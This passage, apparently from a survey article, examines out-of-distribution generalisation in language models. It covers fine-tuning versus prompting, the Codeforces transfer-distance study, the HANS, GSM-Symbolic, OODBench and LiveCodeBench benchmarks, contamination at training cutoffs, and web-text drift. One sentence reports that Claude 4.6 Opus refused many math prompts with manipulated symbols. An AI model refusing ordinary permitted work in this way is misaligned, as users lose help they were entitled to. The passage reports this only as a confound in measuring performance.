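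The advantage of prompts also depended on the words used and the model. When the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, accuracy from the prompt fell considerably. On some tests, including syllogisms, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse from the prompt than after plain fine-tuning. The two methods also didn't always use the same data. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents because the model performed worse with longer prompts.

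### Adding the missing inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues combined the two methods. They asked a language model to read the training documents in a prompt and write out what followed from them, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on celebrity reversals as the model with all the documents in its prompt. On the large dataset, it often did better than the prompted model, even on reworded facts that needed no inference.

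This is useful in practice because the shop would generate the inferences once instead of sending the documents with every request. It is less clear that the method makes fine-tuning itself generalise further. One of the prompts for producing the extra data included examples of reversed comparisons, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", so the new training data could contain the same statements that the test asked about. Much of the generalisation had already happened when the model was prompted to produce the extra data, and fine-tuning stored the results.

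Other remedies for the reversal problem also work by giving the model practice in the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. A 340-million-parameter model trained this way reversed 86.4% of facts about invented celebrities that had appeared in only one order. A 4-billion-parameter chatbot-style model, trained to write out each sentence in full after seeing it with gaps, reversed 45.0%.

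Ordinary next-token training stayed near 0% on reversed questions, although many other facts in the data appeared in both orders and could have taught the model that the relation was reversible. The gap-filling methods also fell to 0% if the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for. In the successful models, the internal states for a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues found no linear relationship between the two, though a more complicated one could exist.

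Instructions are harder to store in the weights than facts, because the model has to carry them out. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, trained models on the code of short arithmetic functions and then asked for the functions' outputs without including the code in the prompt. Training on the code alone had little effect. Models did better when they were first trained on 100 other functions, with both the code and worked examples of running it. Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, then got 37% of outputs right for functions it had been trained on only as code.

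In this setting, one piece of code was as useful as up to 100 worked examples, though this comparison doesn't count the practice stage. The models still carried out the instructions less reliably than when the code was in the prompt.

### Learning an artificial language

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on grammar instead of facts and got a different ranking. They generated strings of digits from artificial grammars. In one grammar, the symbol A10 turns into either "3 1" or "1 2 3" with equal probability, and similar rules combine such blocks into longer strings. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same strings either as fine-tuning data or in a prompt. The models received no instructions, so they had to learn the grammar from the strings alone.

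Ghosh and colleagues compared the two methods by testing whether a model finds correct strings more probable than strings with a single error. Comparing only how well the methods predict correct strings would be misleading, because a long prompt or a change in the weights can make all strings of digits more predictable, including wrong ones. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string gets a lower loss than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

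Every model scored above 0.99 when fine-tuned on enough strings, such as 512. Prompting gave much more varied results. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the most that some models could take, the average for a model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting on new strings from the same grammar for most models, and the two were roughly equal for a few, such as Mistral-7B.

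To test out-of-distribution generalisation, the researchers changed one to five rules of the grammar after the model had learned the original. Fine-tuning and prompting performed about equally on the changed grammars, and both did well only when one rule had changed.

This equality is weak evidence about which method generalises better. In the nearest altered grammar, "1 3 2" is a correct block, but the original grammar never produces a 3 followed by a 2, so a learner that knew the original rules perfectly would have no reason to accept it. The rule has changed, as in the shop's reorganisation, and the training strings contain no information about the change. In Lampinen and colleagues' tests, by contrast, the right answers follow from the documents.

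The two studies also tested different kinds of learning. Lampinen and colleagues mostly tested whether models could infer the consequences of particular facts, while Ghosh and colleagues tested whether models could produce more examples of a pattern they had seen many times. Repetition seems to favour fine-tuning. Lampinen and colleagues found the same in a side experiment, in which a model learned an invented operation on mathematical expressions. Learning from the prompt generally worked better with few examples, but with more examples its results hardly changed, while those of fine-tuning steadily improved.

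Ghosh and colleagues and Lampinen and colleagues both found that unfamiliar symbols make learning from a prompt harder. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, in-context learning did worst when the grammar used tokens that were rare in the model's pretraining data, while fine-tuning was less sensitive to the choice of tokens. Performance fell similarly in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments when celebrities were given nonsense names.

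Ghosh and colleagues also compared the two methods on MNLI, a public dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning did better than in-context learning on both familiar and new genres of text, whereas the two had tied on altered grammars. The researchers suspect that some models had seen MNLI in training, and they point out that a new genre is a much vaguer shift than a changed rule.

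### Five distances from one programming problem

Most of these experiments divide test questions into two groups, near and far. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead measured how performance changes with transfer distance, which is how much a test problem differs in specified ways from the example learned. They started with 64 "seed" problems from Codeforces. The main model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, solved each seed at least once in eight attempts, but passed fewer than 60% of the seed's test cases on average.

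Each seed has a version at each of five levels, from D0 to D4. One seed is a maze game with two rows of cells. Cells keep switching between solid ground and lava, and after each switch the program must report whether the player can get from one end to the other. A fast solution keeps a running count of the places where lava in one row touches lava in the other, directly or diagonally. The player can get across whenever the count is zero.

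| Level | What differs from the seed | The maze problem's counterpart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D0 | Nothing | The same maze game, in Python |
| D1 | The programming language | The same maze game, in C++ |
| D2 | The story, but not the tests or the solution | A trolley on two parallel railway lines, whose segments close and reopen |
| D3 | The whole task, within a broad family of algorithms | The fewest buses needed to travel between two cities |
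| D4 | Everything, with no deliberate link to the seed | Whether a path with exactly k steps joins two points of a tree after someone adds an edge |

Counting touching lava cells works unchanged for the railway problem, because closed segments correspond to lava. It doesn't help with the bus problem. GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories for D2, and Gemini-3-Pro checked that each still had the same solution.

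The step from D3 to D4 is less clear. The category that D3 problems share with their seeds can be as broad as "data structures" or "greedy algorithms", and their wording is hardly closer to the seeds' than the D4 problems' wording is. In the maze example, counting buses isn't obviously closer to the seed than finding paths in a tree.

### Comparing methods at the same recall of the seeds

Let rᵢ(M) be the share of attempts on level i in which the original model M writes a program that passes all the tests, and let rᵢ(M_S) be the same share after the model has learned from the seeds S. The gain is

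Gain(i) = rᵢ(M_S) − rᵢ(M)

A model that starts at 0.90 can't gain more than 0.10, so the researchers also divide by the room for improvement:

normalised gain(i) = Gain(i) / (1 − rᵢ(M))

If a score rises from 0.29 to 0.63, the gain is 0.34 and the normalised gain is 0.34/0.71, or about 48% of the distance to a perfect score. The formula is less informative about losses. If a score falls from 0.22 to 0.10, the model has lost more than half of its successes, but the normalised gain is only −15%.

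Training longer usually raises scores on both the seeds (D0) and related problems. A method that does better on D2 may therefore transfer more of what it learned, or may just have learned the seeds more thoroughly. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues saved copies of each model during training and compared those with about the same D0 score, which they call matched memorisation. In-context learning has no saved copies to choose from, so they used whatever D0 score the exemplars produced.

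The trained models in the table all had a D0 score of about 0.7. Reinforcement learning rewarded programs that passed every test, without showing the model a solution. One kind of fine-tuning used reference solutions with worked reasoning, and the other used the model's own successful attempts. For in-context learning, the prompt contained a single solved seed, the one the test problem was derived from or matched with.

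| Method | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Paired exemplar in the prompt | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning on reference solutions | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

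The paired exemplar was the best method on D2, where it raised the score from 0.29 to 0.63, and the worst on D4, where it lowered the score from 0.22 to 0.10. Reinforcement learning reached 0.43 on D2 and 0.34 on D4. Across D1 to D4, the average gain was 0.10 for the exemplar and 0.18 for reinforcement learning, but these averages don't show that the better method differed between datasets. A user whose exemplar closely matches the new problem would still be better off using it than reinforcement learning.

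The rankings change because an exemplar supplies one particular algorithm, while reinforcement learning changes how the model approaches programming problems in general. The exemplar's algorithm solves D2 problems. On D4 it is irrelevant and probably leads the model towards the wrong approach, though a long irrelevant prompt could also distract the model. Reinforcement learning still helps somewhat when a problem is unrelated to the seeds.

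The gain on D4 can serve as an estimate of that general benefit. The gain from reinforcement learning was 0.14 on D2 and 0.12 on D4, so most of the improvement on D2's rewritten problems could have come from better programming overall rather than transfer from the seeds. The gain on D1 was 0.38, so learning from the particular seeds clearly mattered there.

Fine-tuning on reference solutions transferred worst. On D1, an average of 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's programs failed to compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning, which suggests that imitating Python solutions had damaged the model's ability to write C++. Fine-tuning on the model's own solutions preserved far more of the performance on D3 and D4, so the source of the solutions, rather than fine-tuning itself, explains much of the difference at long distances.

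Methods with matching D0 scores can still differ in other ways. Fine-tuning on reference solutions took 1,900 steps to reach 0.69, and each step included all 64 seeds, so the model had seen every solution about 1,900 times. Reinforcement learning took 220 steps. A D0 score can also rise without memorisation, because a model that has become better at programming will solve more of the seeds. The ranking can depend on the D0 score at which the methods are compared. At a D0 of about 0.4, fine-tuning on reference solutions scored 0.41 on D1, while reinforcement learning scored 0.34.

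Adding hints during reinforcement learning helped the model learn the seeds faster but did not widen transfer. D0 reached about 0.6 in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170, but D4 was then 0.27 to 0.29, compared with 0.35 without hints.

### Why a paired exemplar is a favourable test

The researchers gave the model a large advantage on D0 to D2 by choosing the exemplar for it. On D0, the prompt contained the test problem and its solution. On D2, it contained a program that would pass all the new problem's tests, so the model only had to recognise the match and reuse the program. The trained models received no solution and no indication of which seed was relevant. The model with the exemplar still failed 35% of the time on D0, so it evidently didn't just copy the program.

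Part of the difficulty was recognising that the exemplar matched the new problem. In another experiment, the researchers added pseudocode to the exemplar and told the model that the two problems had the same solution. The D2 score rose from 64.4% to 80.1%, but similar help made no clear difference on D3 or D4.

A real user would also have to find the right exemplar. When a language model read all 64 seeds and picked one, it always found the right match for D2 problems, and the score was 0.64. A search based on similar wording found the match 47.5% of the time and scored 0.44. With a random exemplar, the score was 0.21, below the original model's 0.29. These searches could succeed only because the collection contained a problem with an identical solution, which a programmer facing a new task usually won't have.

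The drop on D4 also comes partly from the experiment's design, because the model received an exemplar that was not chosen for any connection to the problem. Choosing an exemplar with similar wording gave 0.20 on D4, close to the original 0.22, and a user could also leave the exemplar out. The D4 result is good evidence that irrelevant examples can hurt performance, but not that using prompts makes a model worse at unfamiliar problems.

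Small differences in scores on the distant levels are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Each level has only 64 problems, and what appears to be the same kind of prompt scored 0.17 on D3 in the main comparison and 0.10 in the experiment with hints. With 256 seeds instead of 64, reinforcement learning still scored higher than fine-tuning on D1 and D2, but the methods scored about the same on D3 and D4.

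The main results also come from a single model with 4 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues repeated the central comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, where a paired exemplar raised D2 from 0.16 to 0.63 and, unlike in the smaller model, also raised D4, from 0.03 to 0.13. A closely matched exemplar helped greatly in both models, but an unrelated one did harm only in the smaller model, which started with a higher D4 score.

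## Benchmarks whose test data differs in kind from the training data

In the Codeforces experiment, the researchers chose which problems to teach the model, so they could write test problems at known distances from those problems. People who build public benchmarks don't control what a model has learned, so they usually start from a well-known dataset and collect or write test items that differ from it in some deliberate way.

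The shop could test its message classifier on messages sent to a garden centre, which are a new domain. It could also write adversarial items, meant to mislead the classifier, such as a billing complaint that mentions a parcel in every sentence. Other tests could combine familiar complaints in ways that never occurred in the training set, or change the products and prices in old messages. If accuracy falls on any of these, the classifier may have learned something narrower than the task. But the new messages may simply be harder to sort, even for a classifier trained on similar ones.

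### A shortcut that passes the usual test

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI, a dataset for this task, relied on shortcuts. The simplest shortcut is to answer "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second.

This often works. "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", and every word of the conclusion is in the first sentence. McCoy and colleagues then wrote pairs such as this one:

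> The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor.

The two cases differ only in word order, so the words overlap just as completely and the shortcut again gives "yes". But the right answer is "no", because it was the actor who paid.

Training on MNLI does little to teach a model the difference. The shortcut gives the right answer for 2,158 of the training pairs it applies to and the wrong answer for 261, so it is right 89% of the time. In about half of the 261 exceptions, only the first sentence contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can get those right with a second shortcut based on negation.

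McCoy and colleagues' test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs generated from templates, and the shortcut fails on half of them. Some pairs test narrower versions of the shortcut, such as accepting any complete clause from the first sentence, which would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". The researchers used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction, so unfamiliar verbs can't explain the failures. The correct rule is the same in both datasets, but a type of pair that is rare in MNLI is common in HANS, which makes HANS a covariate shift relative to MNLI.

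All four models tested, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, did well on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the answer was "yes", but mostly scored below 10% when it was "no". BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object. Difficulty alone is a poor explanation, because a model that found the pairs confusing should have been right about half the time by guessing. On the "no" pairs, these models almost always gave the wrong answer that the shortcut predicts. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data reduced the failures, which suggests that gaps in MNLI were at least partly responsible.

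Templates can only test for shortcuts that researchers have thought of. Nie and colleagues instead built ANLI (2020) in rounds, using human feedback to find items that the models of the time got wrong. This can reveal unexpected weaknesses, but a model's score on items chosen because it fails on them is low by design, so it is a poor measure of how often the model fails on other items. Yuan and colleagues' BOSS suite (2023) extended OOD testing to 20 datasets across five language tasks.

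### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who understands "walk thrice" and "jump" should also understand "jump thrice". SCAN, a dataset of simple commands, tests this ability by asking for the actions each command describes, such as WALK WALK WALK for "walk thrice". *On the Compositional Generalization Gap of In-Context Learning* (Hosseini, Vani and colleagues, 2022) uses SCAN, CFQ and GeoQuery. The last two contain questions to translate into database queries. Each dataset has two parts, which combine words or query structures in different ways.

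The researchers put exemplars from one part in the prompt and took the query either from the same part (in-distribution, or ID) or from the other (OOD). The reference data is therefore the exemplars, and the queries may have been familiar from pretraining. They chose exemplars that covered as many of the query's individual words and symbols as possible, so that the model mainly had to recombine them. Their measure is the share of accuracy that the model loses:

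relative gap = (ID − OOD) / ID

They averaged scores over both parts in each case, which removes the effect of differences in difficulty. Suppose part B has harder queries than part A. With exemplars from the same part, a model scores 80% on A and 60% on B, and with exemplars from the other part it scores 70% and 50%. The averages are 70% and 60%, so the relative gap is 14%. A researcher who always took exemplars from A would compare 80% on A with 50% on B and report a gap of 37.5%, mostly because B is harder.

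On GeoQuery, the gap shrank as models grew in all four model families tested. On CFQ and SCAN, only OpenAI's Codex models got more than 1% right. Models with similar relative gaps can also differ greatly in accuracy. On SCAN, the two Codex models had similar relative gaps, but the larger one averaged about 16% on OOD queries and the smaller one 2%. Increasing the number of exemplars from one to ten narrowed the gap on CFQ and GeoQuery but widened it on SCAN.

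### Whether success on one shifted test predicts success on another

Researchers often test a fine-tuned model on a single out-of-distribution dataset and treat a good score as evidence that it has learned the task properly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* They fine-tuned seven open models on one natural language inference dataset, either MNLI or SNLI, and tested them on seven others. The models were Meta's OPT (2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7 to 32 billion).

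The researchers fine-tuned the models on at most 128 examples. They removed pairs labelled "neutral", leaving two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples, averaged over three runs.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (image captions; the training dataset) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
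| MNLI (ten genres of speech and writing) | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail (science exam questions) | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE (general inference) | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI (what a pronoun refers to) | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS (similar sentences with rearranged words) | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B scored 86.0% on MNLI, which alone would suggest that it generalised well, but only 49.7% on PAWS, no better than guessing. On PAWS it may have been guessing, or it may have answered "yes" whenever two sentences shared most of their words, which would also give about 50% on a balanced test. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, which is why McCoy and colleagues reported results for "yes" and "no" items separately. Which model looks better also depends on the test, since OPT leads OLMo2 by 16 points on SciTail but trails it by 20 on PAWS.

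Boglioni and colleagues then examined how the scores changed during fine-tuning. Scores on two OOD tests can rise together just because the model is getting better at the task in general. To remove this effect, they saved checkpoints during fine-tuning and, for each OOD test d, fitted a curve f_d that predicts OOD accuracy from in-domain accuracy. What remains at checkpoint t is the residual

e_t(d) = s_t(d) − f_d(s_t(in-domain))

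where s_t is accuracy at that checkpoint. The partial correlation between two OOD tests is the ordinary correlation between their residuals:

ρ(d₁, d₂) = corr(e(d₁), e(d₂))

Suppose that at one checkpoint the curves predict 60% on HANS and 65% on PAWS, but the model scores 64% and 62%, so the residuals are +4 and −3 percentage points. The partial correlation is positive if the two residuals tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise when the other falls. A positive correlation means that success on one test is evidence of success on the other beyond what in-domain accuracy already predicts.

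The correlations between tests followed no stable pattern. The same two tests could correlate strongly and positively for one model but negatively for another. The correlations were no stronger in larger models, and no clearer after fine-tuning on MNLI than on SNLI. OPT's OOD accuracy also swung widely during fine-tuning, while OLMo2's was fairly steady, so an OPT result can depend on when the researcher stops training.

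The accuracy table alone is good evidence against relying on a single OOD test. The lack of a pattern in the correlations is harder to interpret. When a model stays near 50% on a test throughout fine-tuning, as OPT did on PAWS, its residuals are mostly noise and won't correlate reliably with anything. The method also compares checkpoints of one model, so it doesn't show whether the better of two finished models on HANS will also be better on ANLI. The study covers only one task and models of at most 32 billion parameters, whose pretraining data may have included the tests. The researchers' checks for contamination were mostly inconclusive.

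### Familiar problems with changed details

Another approach is to alter problems that models already solve. A model that can work out the cost of 12 tickets at £15 each should also be able to work out the cost of 14 at £13. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, into templates and made 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. They tested 25 models, found that accuracy fell consistently on the variants, and suggested that the models were limited in logical reasoning. Researchers still cite the result, and *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), for example, describes the reduction as significant.

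Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models and disputed this. The 5,000 variants look like a large sample, but they come from only 100 problems, and the score on the originals rests on 100 answers. At 85% accuracy, that score alone has a standard error of 3.6 points. Their statistical model allows each template its own difficulty:

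log-odds of a correct answer = a + b · variant + uᵢ

Here "variant" is 1 for an altered problem and 0 for an original, uᵢ is the difficulty of template i, and b measures the effect of altering the problem. This effect was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder. To adjust for this, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each problem. A problem with 12 and 150 gets 1.08 + 2.18 = 3.26, while one with 48 and 950 gets 4.66. Once they included this measure, the effect of altering the problem was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The effect on one small model, phi-2, disappeared when it wrote a program to do the arithmetic. For two others, they found no better explanation than reliance on patterns from training.

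The other 12 models may still have done slightly worse, because a test based on 100 templates easily misses a drop of one or two points. Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that so many models did worse could still be due to chance, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If these happened to be easier than the variants, every model would tend to do worse on the variants. The retest covered only older open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

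Newer models have lost little accuracy on this test. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) gave 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems to Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and its accuracy with written reasoning fell by 1.3 points. Harsher alterations still reduce some models' accuracy much more than others'. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disrupted the text of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two open models.

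Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer many prompts with manipulated symbols. Those refusals matter to a user but are weak evidence about its mathematical ability. The cause of the open models' losses is also unclear, because a model may have to restore the text before solving the problem and could fail at either step.

MATH-Perturb alters difficult competition problems in two ways. A simple alteration leaves the original method of solution usable, while a hard one is meant to make it fail. *SHAPE of Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B solved 94.0% of the simple versions and 84.0% of the hard ones. The problem-solving techniques in its solutions changed more between the original and hard versions than between the original and simple versions. The model had apparently changed its approach to the hard versions and still failed more often, though it may have reused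 the wrong technique in particular cases.

*ReverseMath* (2026) hides one of the numbers in a math problem and supplies the original answer, so the model must find the hidden number. For example, "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each; how many pencils are there?" becomes "36 pencils are packed in boxes of 12; how many boxes are there?" A program can check the answer because the hidden number is known. *ReverseMath* also proposes using these problems for reinforcement learning, which would make them familiar to the model.

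Counterfactual tasks keep a familiar procedure but change one of its usual assumptions. In ordinary arithmetic 27 + 35 is 62, but in base 9 it is 63, because 7 + 5 is one nine plus three. A model that adds correctly in base 10 but fails in base 9 may have memorised patterns of decimal addition. But base 9 is also harder for people who understand addition, so we should expect some loss of accuracy.

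*The Illusion of What If* (2026) uses a different kind of counterfactual test, with open-ended questions that have models work through the consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of six models, but all were far from perfect. The imagined premise can't explain all their errors, since tracing a long chain of causes is difficult in the real world too.

### Images that may lie outside the training data

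The problem of deciding what counts as OOD is particularly clear for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested 14 of them on 20 datasets. One was PACS, which shows common objects in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. Researchers traditionally train a classifier on some of the styles and test it on another. Gemini scored 98.7% and GPT-4V 96.9% without such training. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that the models' training data may already have covered the styles in such datasets, in which case PACS was not OOD for these models.

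The same models did little better than guessing on medical and molecular images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with two possible labels, Gemini scored 50.2% and GPT-4V 46.2%.

*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic method for finding OOD items among ordinary photographs and street scenes. The method classifies pairs of an image and the name of an object in it, rather than the image alone. For example, a photograph of a dog on a beach with a small umbrella in the background can be in-distribution for "dog" but OOD for "umbrella".

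The method uses CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a text matches an image. Let S(x, c) be the score for image x and object name c. A scoring model marks the pair as OOD if

S(x, c) < T or S(x, c) < the highest score for any other name

The researchers set the threshold T to 0.05. Pairs that both scoring models mark as OOD go into OOD-H (for "hard"), and pairs that only one marks go into OOD-S (for "simple"). People then check a sample. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contains an umbrella.

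The justification is that CLIP's training pushes the score up or down with

log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

which measures how much more often an image and a text occur together than they would by chance. A low score therefore suggests a weak association in training. But the second condition marks too much as OOD. If a dog and a cat sit side by side in full view, only one of the two names can have the highest score, so the rule marks the other as OOD. It seems to identify less prominent objects as much as unfamiliar ones.

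All ten models in the main comparison did much worse on these pairs. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0% on in-distribution pairs, 73.4% on OOD-S and 65.1% on OOD-H. Gemini's was 91.1%, 71.8% and 63.5%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's OOD-H accuracy to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy even on in-distribution pairs, to 78.1%. Newer models may do better.

Lin and colleagues offer several arguments that the pairs are OOD. They applied the same method to images from COCO, a public collection that many developers use for training. For 50 models with documented training data, they then searched the text that accompanied each image for mentions of the object. The upper end of the confidence interval for the share of pairs with a mention was at most 5% for 49 of the models, and at most 2% for only 27.

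This shows that the models rarely learned to connect that object with that particular image. It doesn't show that small umbrellas on beaches were rare in their training data, since thousands of other images could have contained one. The 50 models are also not independent evidence, because seven of them are different sizes of InternVL2.5.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, whose training data is secret, Lin and colleagues inferred that the pairs were OOD because accuracy fell about as much as it did for two open models. This inference cannot show whether the fall comes from shift or difficulty, because harder questions would also lower accuracy in all of these models. The same problem affected the design of the benchmark. The researchers tried using one to four scoring models to select the pairs, and most of the models they tested did worst on the pairs selected by two. They took this as a sign that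 these pairs were closest to the tested models' real OOD data, but the pairs may simply have contained the hardest questions.

They compared OOD-H with a set of deliberately hard examples, on which an object detector had been uncertain. Only 206 of the 5,079 OOD-H pairs from COCO, or about 4%, were also in the hard set (the paper prints 0.0406%). Nine models lost similar amounts of accuracy on OOD-H, but their losses on the hard set varied widely, and models that lost more on one set tended to lose less on the other. This is good evidence that the two sets differ. But the hard set covers only objects that confuse a detector, and examples can be hard for other reasons, such as a small object at the edge of a picture being hard to notice.

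### Separating difficulty from shift

A fall in accuracy can be split into two parts if researchers can train a comparable model on data like the shifted test. Let A be the accuracy of the original model and A* the accuracy of the specially trained one. Then

A(reference) − A(shifted) = [A(reference) − A*(shifted)] + [A*(shifted) − A(shifted)]

The first bracket estimates how much harder the shifted test is, and the second estimates how much accuracy the model loses because it wasn't trained on such data. If a model falls from 90% to 65%, and a comparable model trained on such data scores 70% on the shifted test, then difficulty accounts for 20 of the 25 points lost and the shift for 5.

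Zhang, Li and colleagues ran a similar check on their medical and molecular images. They trained a simple classifier on the features that CLIP extracts from the images, using the correct labels. The classifier did much better than GPT-4V and Gemini, although the researchers consider CLIP weaker at extracting features than most newer models. The images therefore contained enough usable information, and a lack of suitable training explains the two models' failures better than the difficulty of the images does.

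The split is only as reliable as the specially trained model. A model trained on HANS pairs might learn the templates rather than the grammar, which would make A* too high and exaggerate the effect of the shift. Similarly, training on rewritten MuSR stories raised accuracy on MuSR without a clear gain on other detective stories. Outsiders can't train a comparable version of a large commercial model, but they can still control for particular sources of difficulty, as Długosz and colleagues did with the size of numbers, or use the same queries in both conditions, as Hosseini and colleagues did.

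None of these controls shows that the test was new relative to the pretraining data. HANS is demonstrably different from MNLI, which was enough to test generalisation in a model that learned the task from MNLI. But a current chatbot may have been trained on HANS itself, papers about it and thousands of similar exercises.

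## Studies of performance on newer data

Developers can't have trained a model on a test question written after the model's training data ends (its training cutoff). If the cutoff is December 2025, an exam question first published in February 2026 is new to the model, and outsiders can tell this without seeing the data. The question may still resemble older ones, and the guarantee fails if the stated cutoff is wrong or the model can search the web during the test.

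Recent items are also closer to real use, because people always use a model after its developers have collected the training data. A random split mixes items from many years, so it estimates average performance across those years, which can mislead. According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models did worse on text written after their training period, and that making the models larger did not fix this by itself.

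### LiveCodeBench

Programming contests are a convenient source of dated problems. For *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Jain, Han and colleagues collected 511 problems published between May 2023 and May 2024 on three contest sites (LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces), along with their publication dates. They use a time-based split, scoring each model only on problems published after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer doesn't give a cutoff. The score, pass@1, is the share of attempts in which the model's program passes every test.

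The dates can also reveal contamination. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month of the model's release. GPT-4o did worse on LeetCode problems from November 2023 onwards, just after its cutoff. DeepSeek's drop is far too large to be chance, even though monthly scores are noisy with only about 18 LeetCode problems a month. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly steady, which suggests that these models had trained on LeetCode problems in particular.

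A lower score after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) asked five models to forecast events decided at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of their questions, probably because a model knows more about the background to events that come soon after its cutoff. When the researchers used the same short period for all five models, the differences nearly vanished.

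Having seen the answers in training should make a model's scores drop abruptly at its training cutoff, whereas outdated knowledge should lower them gradually. Zhang and Stadie therefore looked for sudden drops in LiveCodeBench scores, measured relative to models with later cutoffs. GPT-4o lost 9.0 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 9.5 at their respective cutoffs, and neither had a significant drop at any other date tested. Harder problems would have lowered the comparison models' scores too, so contamination is the best explanation for the drops.

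In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but showed no clear decline on the rewritten versions. If the newer problems had just been harder, the decline should have remained after rewriting. Rewriting a problem also doesn't remove the original from the training data, so the lack of a decline on newer problems doesn't show that a benchmark is free of contamination.

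LiveCodeBench no longer works as a time-based test for the newest models. Its 1,055-problem version ends in April 2025, while GPT-5.5, for example, has a cutoff of December 2025. Vals AI has stopped adding models to its *LiveCodeBench* leaderboard because scores are so high. Claude Fable 5.1 was in first place at 90.52% in September 2026. Fresh problems would again protect against copying, though developers could still train on similar ones.

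Models are also harder to compare when they are tested only on new problems. *CurveShift* (2026) kept only results on problems published after each model's release, which left about 15% of the results and meant that each model was scored on problems from a different period.

### How web text changes

The most extensive study of how time affects evaluation is *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026), by Thomas, Block and Goldblum. They began with three large pretraining datasets of web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The longest-running dataset covers 2013 to 2025. Over the years the typical page became longer and easier to compress, and the mix of subjects moved steadily away from that of 2013.

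Some of this drift comes from how Common Crawl collects pages. It widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. Text that a detector classified as AI-generated became much more common after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, but most of the other trends had begun long before.

To find out whether the drift affects models, Thomas and colleagues trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of each collection, always with the same amount of text. They then tested every model on every year. Let L(s,t) be the loss on text from year t of the model trained on year s. The excess loss is

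ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t)

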